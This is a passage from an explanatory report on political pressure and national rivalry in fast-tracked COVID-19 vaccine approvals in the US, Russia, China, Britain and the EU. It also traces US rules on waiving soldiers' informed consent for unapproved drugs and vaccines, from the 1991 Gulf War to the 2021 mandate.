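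Krause infers that the pressure came from outside the FDA, because mandates are not the agency's responsibility. In June 2024 the Republican majority on a House Judiciary subcommittee charged that the administration had pressured the FDA to "cut corners" and lower its standards, as quoted in Heartland Daily News' *FDA Hid COVID Shot Side Effects* (2024). The Federalist's *Biden Admin Ignored Vaccine Safety Protocols To Fast-Track Its Covid Shot Mandates* (2024) quotes a passage alleging that, to meet a White House deadline, Woodcock and Marks removed experts who raised concerns.

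Marks had given his defence four months before that report. According to the House Oversight Committee's *Americans Deserve Improved Vaccine Injury and Compensation Systems*, he testified that the approval "needed to move as rapidly as possible" and that officials had acknowledged it could allow mandates, so mandates were plainly part of the discussion. Krause's account gives less support to the claim of a White House deadline, because he recalls that Marks gave staff no new date and told them only to finish as soon as they could. The Delta variant could also explain the change of mind in July without political pressure.

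The charge that the FDA lowered its standards is only partly convincing. Its 2020 guidance called for at least six months of safety monitoring before a licence. When it approved the vaccine, the agency said that about 12,000 vaccinated volunteers had been followed for that long, a little over half of the total. It largely kept to its standard for evidence but cut back the review process. It held no advisory committee meeting and skipped its own laboratory tests of the vaccine, which were usual for new vaccines but not required. It also waited until 8 November, eleven weeks after approval, to publish a summary of its review. Krause points out that these were odd shortcuts if the purpose was to reassure hesitant people.

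Faster licensing probably saved some lives. Walensky reported more than 500 COVID-19 deaths a day in mid-August, mostly among the unvaccinated. If nearly all of those deaths were among the roughly 70 million unvaccinated adults, vaccinating a million of them 23 days earlier would have prevented about 150 deaths, and more as the wave grew. The total depends on how many people got vaccinated because of the licence and the mandates, which nobody knows precisely.

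### Why did Gruber and Krause leave?

Gruber resigned on 27 August and Krause on 30 August. *2 top FDA officials resigned over the Biden administration's booster-shot plan* (Collman, 2021) summarises reports based on unnamed sources. A former senior FDA official said the two thought the CDC was making decisions that belonged to the FDA, that they were upset with Marks for not defending the agency's role, and that the booster announcement was the last straw. Another official attributed their departure to differences with Marks. *Workers fired over vaccine compliance 'stinks of hypocrisy'* (Fox News, 2024) reports that Krause later testified he had quit in protest over political pressure. The accounts are compatible because the loss of the Pfizer review and the booster plan came within a month of each other. Jeff Zients, the White House coronavirus coordinator, replied in 2021 that the country's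 leading health officials had made the booster decision and that it still depended on the FDA.

On 13 September, while still at the FDA, Gruber and Krause published a paper in *The Lancet* with 16 other vaccine experts. By Krause's account, they reviewed 93 studies and concluded that protection against severe disease was not waning, even against Delta. They argued that not everyone needed a booster yet, though older people and those with weak immune systems might, and that doses would save more lives if given to unvaccinated people.

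Marks then removed Gruber from managing the FDA's advisory committee meeting on Pfizer's booster, which was four days away. Marks had a fair reason, though Krause presents the removal as another override. Officials running a public review had just published their answer to the question under review, which is close to what they had objected to the White House doing.

### Two votes and a narrower authorisation

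The advisory committee met on 17 September. Marks had invited Israeli researchers to present data supporting boosters, although neither the committee nor Gruber's office had reviewed the data beforehand. Krause warned of "healthy vaccinee" bias, in which healthier people get a booster sooner and so do better than people who haven't had one, even if the booster does nothing.

The committee voted 16 to 2 that Pfizer's trial data did not support approving a booster for everyone aged 16 and over. It then voted unanimously that the benefits outweighed the risks for people aged 65 and over. The first vote was on full approval and the second on emergency use, which has a different legal test, but the change of age group probably mattered more. The following week the FDA authorised boosters for people aged 65 and over, and for younger adults who were at high risk of severe COVID-19 or often exposed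 to the virus through their work or living situation. Boosters were therefore available close to the date the White House had announced, but not to all adults as it had promised.

The CDC's own committee met next, and on 23 September it voted nine to six against recommending boosters for the last of these groups. Walensky recommended them anyway within hours. The FDA had just authorised boosters for that group, with support from members of its own committee, so she was choosing between two sets of advisers. Her critics accused her of overruling scientists to rescue a White House plan, but her recommendation fell well short of what the White House had announced.

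On 19 November the FDA extended boosters to all adults without calling its committee back, and the CDC's advisers agreed the same day. In October Pfizer had reported new evidence from a randomised trial of about 10,000 people who had already had two doses. Five people given a booster fell ill, compared with 109 given a placebo. Random assignment removes the healthy vaccinee problem, but the trial could not show much about severe disease because few people in either group became seriously ill.

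### Who was right, and about whom?

Later data support the White House's position on older people. Mark Thompson and colleagues at the CDC (2022) compared patients in ten states. Six months or more after the second dose, protection against hospitalisation was 81 per cent while Delta dominated and 57 per cent once Omicron took over in December. A third dose raised those figures to 94 and 90 per cent. Healthy vaccinee bias may inflate them, but hardly enough to erase the gain. If an older person's chance of going to hospital unvaccinated was 2 per cent, the figures imply that about one booster in 385 prevented a hospital stay under Delta, and one in 150 under Omicron. Krause and Gruber had accepted that older people might benefit, so the disagreement was mostly about timing. They were too confident that protection against severe disease was holding, and the administration's forecast turned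 out to be correct, partly because of a variant that nobody had seen in August.

Boosters are harder to judge for young men, because the mRNA vaccines occasionally cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. Matthew Oster and colleagues (2022) counted about 52 reports per million second doses of Pfizer's vaccine among men aged 18 to 24, and roughly a tenth of that rate among women of the same age. Kevin Bardosh and colleagues (2022), who opposed university booster mandates, estimated that 22,000 to 30,000 previously uninfected people aged 18 to 29 would need a booster to prevent one hospitalisation. That is 33 to 45 hospital stays prevented per million boosters, slightly fewer than the expected number of myocarditis cases among young men if a third dose carried the same risk as a second.

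The comparison is close and depends on debatable figures. Most vaccine myocarditis was mild, third doses seem to have caused less of it than second doses, and COVID-19 itself can inflame the heart. But many young men had already had the virus by then and stood to gain even less from a booster. For them the committee's 16 to 2 vote looks sound, and a recommendation that left the choice to the patient would have fitted the evidence better than a campaign for every adult. Many American colleges later required boosters for their students, including those who had already been infected.

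## How did national rivalry affect vaccine approvals in Russia, China and Europe?

Governments outside the United States also hurried COVID-19 vaccines, and some treated approval as a race against other countries. Russia and China allowed vaccination outside trials months before a large trial had shown that the vaccines worked. Britain and the European Union also moved faster than usual, but waited for the results of Pfizer's trial.

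| Vaccine | Use outside trials allowed from | First efficacy result from a large trial |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese vaccines, in China | 22 July 2020 | 9 December 2020 |
| Sputnik V, in Russia | 11 August 2020 | 11 November 2020 |
| Pfizer, in Britain | 2 December 2020 | 9 November 2020 |
| Pfizer, in the EU | 21 December 2020 | 9 November 2020 |

### Russia registers Sputnik V

In April 2020 a Russian government decree let the health ministry conditionally register medicines in an emergency, before companies had finished the usual trials. On 11 August the ministry registered a vaccine from the Gamaleya Institute, a state institute in Moscow. President Vladimir Putin endorsed it the same day and said that one of his daughters had taken it. Its backers named it Sputnik V, after the Soviet satellite that reached orbit before any American one in 1957. Russian officials compared the registration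 to the space race, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Sputnik V* (2020). Danny Altmann, an immunologist at Imperial College London, objected in Chemistry World's *Sputnik V to be approved without large human trial data* that vaccines should not be a matter of "Cold War political dispute".

Russia registered Gamaleya's vaccine on 11 August, after the institute had tested it on 76 people in two small trials without placebo groups. Recipients get two injections three weeks apart, each using a different adenovirus (a type of cold virus) to carry the instructions for the spike protein. In the main trial, only 20 volunteers had received both viruses. If none of 20 people has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 14 per cent. The BMJ reported that the trial's public record listed 180 days of check-ups but gave the trial's dates as 17 June to 10 August.

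Russia's registration of Sputnik V allowed narrower use than the announcement suggested. Pulitzer Center's *Russia's Approval of a COVID-19 Vaccine Is Less Than Meets the Press* (2020), republished from *Science*, reports that the certificate limited the vaccine to small groups such as medical staff and the elderly until 1 January 2021. Svetlana Zavidova, who heads an association of Russian clinical research organisations, had asked the ministry the day before registration to wait for a proper trial. She also compared the Russian procedure to the FDA's emergency authorisation. The comparison is fair, since Sputnik V could arguably have met the American test of "may be effective" too. But the FDA had advised companies to meet a stricter standard than that test and had promised public committee meetings.

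Russia had no similar committee. Alexey Chumakov, a researcher in Moscow, told *Science* that the ministry did not consult scientists as the FDA does, and guessed that the vaccine had a 20 per cent chance of making things worse. The ministry could say it had followed a decree issued four months earlier, but that decree allowed registration after tests on 76 volunteers, so it did little to restrain a ministry whose government wanted to be first.

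### Did Sputnik V work?

Russia announced 92 per cent efficacy for its vaccine on 11 November, two days after Pfizer's announcement, as *The Coming of Age of Nucleic Acid Vaccines during COVID-19* notes. The figure was based on 20 cases of COVID-19, which is consistent with a true efficacy between about 74 and 98 per cent. Pfizer had waited for 94 cases before announcing its result.

Denis Logunov and colleagues at Gamaleya published a fuller analysis in *The Lancet* in February 2021. *A Comprehensive Review about the Molecular Structure of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome* reports that 62 of 4,902 people given the placebo and 16 of 14,964 given the vaccine developed COVID-19, an efficacy of 91.6 per cent.

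Other scientists soon found inconsistent numbers in the paper, which the Russian team blamed on typing errors. A more serious criticism is that the reported efficacy was improbably similar across age groups. It was between 90.0 and 92.7 per cent in all five groups, although each had few cases. In the youngest group, one vaccinated person and four on the placebo fell ill, and one more case among the vaccinated would have cut the efficacy from 92 to 84 per cent. Even if the vaccine protected every age equally well, the chance of five results this close together is well under 1 per cent.

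People who search a paper for odd patterns will sometimes find one that arose by chance, so finding one does not prove that anyone invented data. In 2022 statisticians from Australia and Singapore asked for the volunteers' anonymised individual records, which would help settle the question.

Evidence from other countries suggests that Sputnik V worked well, whatever its exact efficacy. A Mexican study compared about 790,000 vaccinated adults with 4.8 million unvaccinated ones and found that Sputnik V was 81 per cent effective against hospitalisation and Pfizer's vaccine 84 per cent. A study of older people in Buenos Aires also found strong protection against death. These figures may be inflated because healthier people are more likely to get vaccinated, but this bias affects every vaccine in the studies.

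### What foreign regulators found

Igor Matovič, Slovakia's prime minister, bought 2 million doses of Russia's Sputnik V vaccine in March 2021 without waiting for the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's regulator, to approve it. The Slovak regulator reported that the first 200,000 doses did not have the same characteristics as the vaccine in the *Lancet* study. It also lacked about 80 per cent of the data it needed. The purchase caused a political crisis, and Matovič resigned. His successor's government sent samples to a laboratory in Hungary, which called the results satisfactory. Slovakia began offering the vaccine in June despite its own regulator's negative review. Only 18,500 people took it, and 160,000 doses went back to Russia.

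Brazil's regulator, Anvisa, refused imports of Sputnik V in April 2021. The adenoviruses in the vaccine should be unable to multiply in the body, but the quality limit set by its developer, Gamaleya, allowed up to 5,000 per dose that could. Gamaleya's documents recorded fewer than 100 in the batches it had tested, which may mean none if the test could not detect smaller numbers. Gamaleya denied that there were any. In June, Anvisa allowed limited imports under conditions.

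The Russian Direct Investment Fund, the state fund that financed Sputnik V, insisted for more than a month that it had applied for an EMA review, and EMA kept denying it. Fortune (2021) called this "an extraordinary standoff". The review started on 4 March. By July, EMA had received "incomplete" clinical data and "hardly any" manufacturing data, according to a Reuters report summarised by The Moscow Times (2021). WHO inspected nine sites that made the vaccine, found problems at a plant in Ufa, and suspended its own review in September. Neither EMA nor WHO had approved Sputnik V when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

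Russian officials suspected political bias, and the chair of EMA's management board had given them some grounds by comparing national emergency approvals of Sputnik V to "Russian roulette". But the Slovak and Brazilian regulators, EMA and WHO all had similar complaints about missing data or manufacturing. Good results in a Moscow trial could not show that a factory in Ufa was making the same product. The 1955 polio vaccination campaign went wrong because of a similar difference between the trial vaccine and the factory product.

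### What did Russia gain by registering early?

The vaccine's maker said it could produce 1.5 million doses a year. Between August and the start of mass vaccination on 5 December, that rate would yield about 480,000 doses, enough for 240,000 people. Even if one in 1,000 of them would otherwise have died of COVID-19 in those months, a high guess for a group that included many working doctors, early registration would have saved at most about 240 lives.

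Early registration may have caused many more deaths by reducing trust than it prevented. The Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, found that 58 per cent of Russians did not want Sputnik V in December 2020, and 62 per cent did not want it in late February 2021, after the *Lancet* paper. One per cent of Russian adults is about 1.1 million people. If early registration put that many people off vaccination, and one in 500 of them died as a result, it caused about 2,200 deaths, nine times the number it could have prevented.

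Nobody knows whether Russia's early approval of its own vaccine deterred many people from getting vaccinated, because many Russians already distrusted official medicine. But by June 2022 only 51 per cent of the population had completed a course, although a domestic vaccine had been available for a year and a half. In England, almost 87 per cent of adults had received a first dose by July 2021.

Zavidova also worried that registration would harm trials of other vaccines in Russia, according to Scientific American's *Russia's Fast-Track Coronavirus Vaccine Draws Outrage over Safety* (2020). Gamaleya ran its own placebo trial, but stopped recruiting in December at about 31,000 of a planned 40,000 volunteers.

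Sputnik V's later success does not show that Russia's health ministry was right to register it in August 2020. CureVac, a German company, also had encouraging early results for its mRNA vaccine, which proved only 48 per cent effective in a large trial in 2021. If Sputnik V had proved equally weak, the ministry would have registered it on the same evidence.

### China's emergency programme

China's vaccine law of 2019 lets health authorities permit limited emergency use of vaccines that the regulator has not approved. Companies could apply for emergency use of COVID-19 vaccines from 4 April 2020. In June, the military approved a vaccine from CanSino, a Chinese company, for its own use. Civilian injections began on 22 July, but the government revealed this only a month later and did not name the vaccine, according to *China has been vaccinating key workers with unapproved COVID-19 vaccines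 for weeks* (Barrett, 2020). The National Health Commission's *Official* (2020) lists medical workers, front-line pandemic staff and customs workers among those eligible. Zheng Zhongwei, who led the government's vaccine task force, said the programme had consent forms, side-effect monitoring and compensation plans (Pan, 2020, *China approves emergency usage of COVID-19 vaccines, official says*).

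By November Sinopharm, a state-owned company, said about a million people had received its vaccines (Fortune's *A Chinese vaccine maker says its inoculated 1 million people* (2020)). Zheng said officials had received no reports of serious reactions. Without a comparison group, though, these reports can't show whether the vaccines prevent disease.

The programme is hard to justify under the approve-or-wait rule. Mainland China reported no COVID-19 deaths between May 2020 and January 2021, so on official figures even a perfect vaccine would have saved almost nobody at home. The companies had to run their large trials abroad because there was too little virus in China. A side effect that harmed one recipient in 10,000 would have hurt about 100 people. Vaccination made more sense for people going to work in countries with large outbreaks, and a small programme could have covered them.

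It is harder to show that rivalry was the motive in China than in Russia. Chinese officials presented the vaccination programme as protection against imported cases. But China was competing for prestige and export orders, and officials had told the world little about the vaccines when the injections began.

### Sinovac's conflicting efficacy figures

Sinovac, a private Chinese company, tested its vaccine CoronaVac with partners in several countries. In January 2021 its Brazilian partner announced an efficacy of 78 per cent, and five days later 50 per cent. The Indonesian trial gave 65 per cent. The Turkish trial gave 91 per cent in a first announcement based on 29 cases, and later 84 per cent.

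The two Brazilian efficacy figures for CoronaVac came from the same trial. It had recruited health workers, who were constantly exposed to the virus, and it counted infections so mild that the patients needed no treatment. Efficacy was 50 per cent with those mild cases included and 78 per cent without them. Each of Sinovac's trial partners chose its own definitions and announced its own result, so health ministers could not reliably compare CoronaVac with Pfizer's vaccine. The harmonised American protocols were meant to avoid this problem.

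WHO listed Sinopharm's vaccine for emergency use in May 2021 and Sinovac's, called CoronaVac, in June, which allowed United Nations agencies to buy them. In a Chilean study of about 10 million people, CoronaVac was 66 per cent effective against COVID-19 and 86 per cent effective against death. Many countries could not get Pfizer's vaccine that spring, and for them CoronaVac was far better than waiting, so Chinese exports probably saved a great many lives. But most of the exports came after the trial results were out, so they do not justify injecting a million people before then.

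### When rivalry slows approval

Rivalry can also keep a good vaccine out of a country. BioNTech, the German company that developed Pfizer's vaccine, had a Chinese partner, Fosun, which sought approval on the mainland. The Chinese regulator never approved the vaccine for the general population, although Hong Kong used it from early 2021. The lack of approval mainly harmed people who would have accepted only a foreign vaccine, because three doses of CoronaVac also protected well against severe disease. China's larger failure was that many of its oldest citizens had not had three doses of any vaccine when the virus spread freely at the end of 2022.

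In January 2021, Hungary became the first EU country to authorise Sputnik V. It also wanted Sinopharm's vaccine, and a government decree that month created a route to approval for vaccines that at least a million people had received elsewhere. This was a very weak test, since a useless vaccine could pass if enough people had been injected. A government that wanted to export a vaccine could meet the requirement by giving it to its own citizens.

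### Britain moves first

Britain authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 2 December 2020, nine days before the United States and 19 days before the EU. The health department had asked for temporary authorisation on 17 November, according to the *Summary Public Assessment Report for Pfizer/BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine* from the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which is part of that department. The MHRA's outside advisers, the Commission on Human Medicines, discussed the application on 30 November, and a minister then made the formal decision on the MHRA's advice.

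This application rested on the results of Pfizer's large trial, unlike those for hydroxychloroquine and plasma, on which the FDA gave way. The formal arrangements look worse than the FDA's, though, because the government was the applicant and a politician made the final decision.

The MHRA saved time with a rolling review, assessing data as they arrived instead of waiting for a complete application. *Conditions of Authorisation for Pfizer/BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine* (2020) limited the authorisation to identified batches. The MHRA (2025) told the official pandemic inquiry that it "entirely rejected" any suggestion that government pressure had changed its approach. It cited an expert witness, Stephen Evans, who thought that the vaccines had probably received more scrutiny than usual. The agency was defending itself, but American and European regulators examined the same trial and reached the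 same conclusion within three weeks, which is better evidence that Britain had kept its standard.

British ministers nevertheless presented the approval date as a national victory. Matt Hancock, the health secretary, credited Brexit for the speed. Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, said that Britain had better regulators than France, Belgium or the United States because it was a better country.

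Hancock was wrong about the law. EU rules applied in Britain until 31 December 2020, as the inquiry's lawyers pointed out, and the MHRA used a British provision for temporary supply that was compatible with them. EU members could have done the same. The boasts came after the decision, so they could not have influenced it, but people who already thought the vaccine was a political project could quote them.

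Heather Hallett, the judge who chaired the inquiry, found in 2026 that the vaccines had gone through rigorous trials and regulatory approval (Hallett, in *Module 4 Chair's Statement*). *Vaccine Success, System Failure*, a critical newsletter article from Trust the Evidence, replies that regulation put "speed and optics" ahead of learning. It mainly criticises regulators for making too little use of patient records to look for side effects after vaccination began. Hallett partly concedes this point by recommending that regulators have up-to-date patient data from across the UK. The criticism concerns what happened after 2 December, though, not the evidence for authorising the vaccine.

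Hallett cites an estimate that COVID-19 vaccines saved about 475,000 lives in England and Scotland by March 2023. Britain's early start accounts for very little of the whole programme's benefit. Britain gave its first dose on 8 December, and most EU countries began 19 days later, on 27 December. By then roughly 800,000 people in Britain had had an injection. Assuming that 500,000 of them were over 80, that one in 300 people of that age would otherwise have died of COVID-19 in 19 days (about the rate in January 2021), and that one dose prevented three-quarters of those deaths, the head start saved about 1,250 lives. The real number is probably lower, because doses were scarce and clinics could have used up the stockpile quickly after a later start.

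### The European agency brings its meeting forward

EMA at first defended its slower timetable. It was preparing a conditional marketing authorisation, a fuller licence than Britain's, which would cover the whole EU and put continuing legal duties on the company. It had scheduled its decisive meeting for 29 December. On 15 December, when Americans and Britons were already getting injections and the German government was asking for approval before Christmas, EMA moved the meeting to 21 December, explaining that Pfizer and BioNTech had sent the extra data it had requested. The data and the political pressure probably both played a part. EMA recommended the vaccine on 21 December, and the European Commission authorised it that evening.

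Emails that hackers stole from EMA give a partial view of the weeks before it cleared the vaccine. EMA said the hackers had altered some of the material before publishing it, so the emails may not be fully reliable. *Le Monde* reported that an EMA official had described a November call with the Commission as tense and at times unpleasant. The emails also show that reviewers raised a serious objection that month. Only about 55 per cent of the mRNA was intact in some factory batches, compared with 78 per cent in the trial batches, and nobody knew how much that mattered. In newer batches, 70 to 75 per cent was intact, and EMA cleared the vaccine after the company had dealt with the objection.

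## Can a government give soldiers unapproved products without their consent?

An army can develop a product, ask a regulator in the same government for permission to use it, and order its troops to take it. A soldier who refuses may face a court-martial. The United States first confronted this problem openly in the months before the 1991 Gulf War and has changed its rules several times since.

Informed consent means agreeing to take an experimental product after learning its expected risks and benefits. US law requires it for unapproved drugs unless the doctors in charge consider it "not feasible" or against the patient's interests. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Doe v. Sullivan* (1991), until 1990 the FDA limited "not feasible" to cases where a patient in mortal danger could not communicate, there was no time to reach a representative, and no accepted treatment was as likely to work.

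### Two products for the Gulf

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. It had used chemical weapons against Iran and its own Kurdish civilians in the 1980s, so the Pentagon wanted to protect U.S. troops with two products that the FDA had not approved for that use.

The first was pyridostigmine bromide (PB), a tablet. Nerve gas disables an enzyme that the body needs to control its muscles, and the nerve gas soman soon makes the damage permanent. PB protects some of the enzyme by occupying it for a few hours, but it helps only soldiers who also receive two antidotes after exposure. Doctors had long prescribed PB for a muscle disease at 900 mg a day or more, and the troops would take 90 mg. The second product, botulinum toxoid, was a vaccine against the toxin that causes botulism. Laboratory workers had used it for over 20 years.

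Researchers could not ethically expose volunteers to nerve gas to test whether PB worked, so the evidence came from monkeys and other animals. FDA reviewers thought it reasonable to extrapolate from these animals to humans but admitted to "less than full certainty".

GulfLINK's *The History of the Interim Rule*, a chapter of Richard Rettig's study for the research organisation RAND, describes the negotiations. At a meeting on 30 August, the Pentagon asked for immediate relief from the consent requirement. FDA officials asked who would decide if they refused a product that the Pentagon wanted to deploy, but the meeting ended without an answer.

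### The argument from military necessity

Enrique Mendez, the Pentagon's top health official, argued for waiving consent in a letter of 30 October. He wrote that a soldier who refuses protection and is then gassed may die, endanger the rest of the unit and put the mission at risk. Commanders can't keep everyone who refuses out of the battle, he argued, and sending them in unprotected would be wrong. Mendez concluded that in combat these concerns had to override a soldier's preference. He proposed that the FDA commissioner, who is outside the chain of command, decide each case.

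This is a good argument for handing out the tablets, but the case for compulsion also depends on how many soldiers would refuse. Suppose there was a 1 per cent chance that Iraq would gas 10,000 troops, and that PB would save 3,000 of them if it did. Giving it to everyone would save 30 lives on average. Compulsion would account for three of those 30 if one in ten soldiers would have refused, and for 15 if half would have. Rettig's history contains no estimate of how many would have refused.

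Critics said the plan violated the Nuremberg Code, the principles on human experiments drawn up after the Nazi trials. Rettig points out that the Nazis experimented in secret, whereas the FDA published its reasoning, but publication doesn't address the lack of consent. The Pentagon replied that it was treating soldiers, not doing research on them. Even so, the Pentagon developed the products, employed the people taking them and judged the threat, and consent rules exist partly because people in that position can be too confident.

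Another objection, from the consumer group Public Citizen, was that PB could weaken the antidotes against two other nerve gases, sarin and VX. If so, the right choice depended on which gas Iraq would use, and commanders could not know that either.

### The FDA changes its rule

On 21 December 1990 the FDA issued an interim rule, effective immediately, that let its commissioner waive consent for a particular product in a particular military operation (FDA's *Informed Consent for Human Drugs and Biologics* (1990)). Before granting a waiver, the commissioner had to find that withholding the product would be against the troops' best interests and that no satisfactory alternative existed. A review board, the kind of committee that checks research on people, also had to approve beforehand.

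The Pentagon asked for both waivers a week later and had them by 8 January. The FDA made some demands. Its reviewers noticed that Army manuals implied PB had been proven to work in humans, and the Pentagon supplied a correction. *Letter from David Kessler, M.D* (Kessler, 1991) granted the PB waiver based on a Pentagon promise to tell all personnel about the risks and benefits.

Review by military boards was a weaker check than it appeared. According to FDA's *Human Drugs and Biologics* (1999), the first board to consider the botulinum vaccine recommended giving it with consent. A different board then approved its use without consent, and it is unclear whether that board knew of the first board's recommendation.

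The FDA bent its standard for consent by loosening the criterion within four months at the request of the only applicant that needed the change. But it made the change in writing, before deciding on either product, and the threat it cited was real.

An anonymous soldier in Saudi Arabia sued on 11 January. A district judge dismissed the case within three weeks, mainly because he thought courts should not review military decisions. In July, Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote for the appeals court that it could review the case because the soldier was challenging a civilian agency's rule, not a commander's order. But the court upheld the rule, because "not feasible" could reasonably include "impracticable". It also noted that neither the Pentagon's requests nor the FDA's answers had to be public, so soldiers might not find out in time to sue.

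### What happened to the promises

The air war began nine days after the last waiver. The Pentagon estimates on GulfLINK, its website about Gulf War illnesses, that 250,000 troops took at least some PB. About 8,000 received the botulinum vaccine. Commanders told 41,650 soldiers in one corps to take PB. About half had side effects, but only 483 medical visits followed. Iraq never used nerve gas, so nobody learned whether the tablets would have worked.

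FDA's *Letter from Department of Health and Human Services to Edward D. Martin* (1997) lists what went wrong. The information on PB did not reach all the troops, and 47 per cent of those surveyed later said they had been told too little. Some took the wrong dose or ignored the order. The FDA later concluded that the packs lacked the label the Pentagon had agreed to. After the war, the Army wrote to the commanders of 42 hospital units to look for side effects. Only 23 replied, and most counted just their own medical staff.

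The botulinum vaccine records were worse, because the Pentagon classified the list of units that received the vaccine, so medics did not enter the shots in soldiers' permanent records. Commanders in the Gulf had too little vaccine for everyone and decided to make it voluntary, apparently without telling Washington until the fighting was over. The FDA had granted the consent waiver because the Pentagon said that troops could not be given a choice. Since the vaccine was voluntary, the Pentagon needed signed consent forms, but it could not find any.

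Missing records also made it harder to find out whether PB harmed anyone. Thousands of veterans later reported pain, poor sleep and memory loss. A RAND review found that PB could cause such symptoms, but the research was inconclusive (DVIDS's *Pentagon Projects More Judicious Use of Nerve Agent Drug*). Suppose the drug doubled the risk of a symptom from 10 to 20 per cent. If records misclassified a third of the soldiers who took it and a third of those who didn't, a study would find rates of about 17 and 13 per cent, a difference that is easy to dismiss.

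In 1996 the Pentagon gave troops in Bosnia an unapproved vaccine against tick-borne encephalitis, this time with their consent. It said that it had learned from the Gulf, but 141 of the 588 known recipients had no record of the vaccine in their permanent files. Staff told soldiers that the vaccine was "very safe and very effective", although the approved consent form described its risks. The FDA told the Pentagon that it had no confidence in the Pentagon's ability to meet its obligations. The agency suspected that the officers who made promises to it had no control over the commanders who had to carry them out.

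### The president takes over the waiver

In 1997 the FDA asked the public whether to keep the 1990 rule. Of 134 comments, 119 wanted it revoked and two wanted it kept, one of them from the Pentagon. By mid-1998 the FDA had proposed revocation, the Pentagon had objected, and the dispute was before the White House budget office. Congress settled it that October by giving the power to waive consent to the president alone, according to Rettig's summary on GulfLINK.

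The president could waive consent if obtaining it was not feasible, was against the soldier's interests, or was "not in the interests of national security". He had to apply the FDA's criteria on the first two grounds, but the statute set none for the third. President Bill Clinton filled part of the gap with an executive order, *Improving Health Protection of Military Personnel Participating in Particular Military Operations* (1999). The defence secretary must request the waiver personally. The FDA then certifies whether the request adequately addresses the agency's criteria and whether the protocol for using the drug may go ahead. Two White House advisers give an opinion, and the president decides. A waiver lasts at most a year.

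Under the order, presidents "also consider" the FDA's criteria when they waive consent on national security grounds. A later version of the statute, the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces § 1107*, leaves national security as the only ground for a waiver. The FDA's say over consent therefore seems to rest largely on an executive order, which any president can revoke. The FDA can still refuse to let an experimental protocol proceed.

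In October 1999 the FDA replaced its rule with stricter criteria for the president to apply. The review board must include at least three members from outside the federal government, the Pentagon must be able to track each dose to the person who received it, and every soldier must get a written information sheet beforehand. Moving the decision to the president weakened the FDA, but it also means that a politician has to sign and the Pentagon has to publish a notice. No president is known to have used the power to waive consent.

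The FDA also reduced the need for waivers. It proposed a rule that would let it approve products against lethal agents on animal evidence when human trials would be unethical, and made the rule final in 2002. In February 2003, weeks before the invasion of Iraq, it used the rule to approve PB against soman. The rule's standard of evidence was lower than usual, but the agency had set it in advance and for every applicant.

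### The anthrax shots

In 1997 the Pentagon began a compulsory anthrax vaccination programme. The vaccine was already licensed, so commanders saw no need for consent or a waiver. Six service members and civilian employees sued in 2003, arguing that the licence did not cover inhaled anthrax, the form that a weapon would cause.

The main evidence was a 1950s trial of 1,249 workers at mills that processed goat hair. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia gives the results in *Doe v. Rumsfeld* (2004).

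| | Vaccine | Placebo | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin anthrax | 3 | 15 | 3 |
| Inhaled anthrax | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The vaccine clearly protected workers against skin anthrax. But if a third of the workers had received it and it did nothing against inhaled anthrax, there was still about a 13 per cent chance that all five inhaled cases would occur among the rest. An expert panel told the FDA in 1980 that there were too few inhaled cases to judge whether the vaccine prevented them. The agency proposed to adopt the panel's report in 1985 but did not finish the process for another 18 years.

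On 22 December 2003 Judge Emmet Sullivan halted the military's compulsory anthrax shots. He ruled that the vaccine was investigational when used against inhaled anthrax and that the government could not make soldiers "serve as guinea pigs" (CIDRAP's *Judge orders DoD to stop requiring anthrax shots*). Eight days later the FDA issued its final rule, declaring the vaccine effective against anthrax however people caught it. The agency said in its press release that courts should take this into account.

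The timing strongly suggests that the FDA was helping another department win a lawsuit. Its scientific conclusion had better support, because the Institute of Medicine had reviewed the human and animal evidence and also found the vaccine effective against inhaled anthrax. But the FDA was contradicting its own panel for the first time and had not let the public comment on the change. Sullivan struck down the rule in October 2004 because of the lack of public comment, and the Pentagon paused the shots (CIDRAP's *Court ruling again stops anthrax shots for US soldiers*).

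### The first emergency use authorisation

In July 2004 Congress passed the Project BioShield Act, which gave the FDA its general power to issue EUAs. The FDA first used it in January 2005, for the anthrax vaccine. The government asked Sullivan to recognise the EUA as another lawful way to give the vaccine, alongside informed consent and a presidential waiver, and he modified his injunction in April (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Doe #1 v. Rumsfeld*). There had been no new attack, and the EUA served mainly to restart a programme that his injunction had stopped.

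In return, troops could refuse without punishment. Pentagon officials said in 2006 that about half of those offered the shots had refused. When that many people refuse, compulsion can make a large difference, as the PB example shows. But some troops probably refused because the Gulf War and the earlier compulsory programme had made them distrustful. After taking public comments, the FDA reissued its order in December 2005, and the Pentagon then made the shots compulsory again for some troops.

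Since then the answer has depended mostly on the legal status of the product.

| Status | Can commanders compel troops? | What can the FDA refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Investigational, 1990 to 1998 | If the FDA commissioner waives consent | The waiver |
| Investigational, since 1998 | If the president waives consent | The protocol, but not the waiver |
| EUA | If the president waives the option to refuse, on the Pentagon's reading | The EUA |
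| Licensed for that use | Yes | The licence |

The Pentagon has tried to get around the FDA's authority over medical products. *Enhanced Engagement* (Kelly, 2023) examines how far the Pentagon's own authority over these products depends on the FDA's. In 2017 a draft defence bill would have let the Pentagon authorise unapproved products for its own troops. After the FDA's supporters in Congress objected, a separate act that December kept the decision with the FDA but told it to speed up work on military products.

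### The COVID-19 mandate

About a third of the troops offered COVID-19 vaccines under emergency use authorizations (EUAs) in early 2021 declined them. An EUA normally requires that people be told they can refuse. A companion provision, the U.S. Code's *Emergency use products* (2010), allows the president to waive this requirement for the armed forces, and the Pentagon interpreted the provision to mean that it could not order troops to take the vaccines without a waiver.

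In July 2021 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the government, read the requirement more narrowly. It concluded that the EUA law requires providers to tell people they can refuse a vaccine but does not forbid employers or public bodies to require one. By that reasoning, a presidential waiver would remove only the duty to give that notice. Even so, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin said on 9 August that he would ask President Joe Biden for a waiver by mid-September unless the FDA licensed a vaccine first. The FDA licensed Pfizer's on 23 August, ahead of its reviewers' own schedule, and the next day Austin ordered vaccination with fully licensed vaccines only. Biden therefore did not need to sign a waiver, which would have been the first of its kind.

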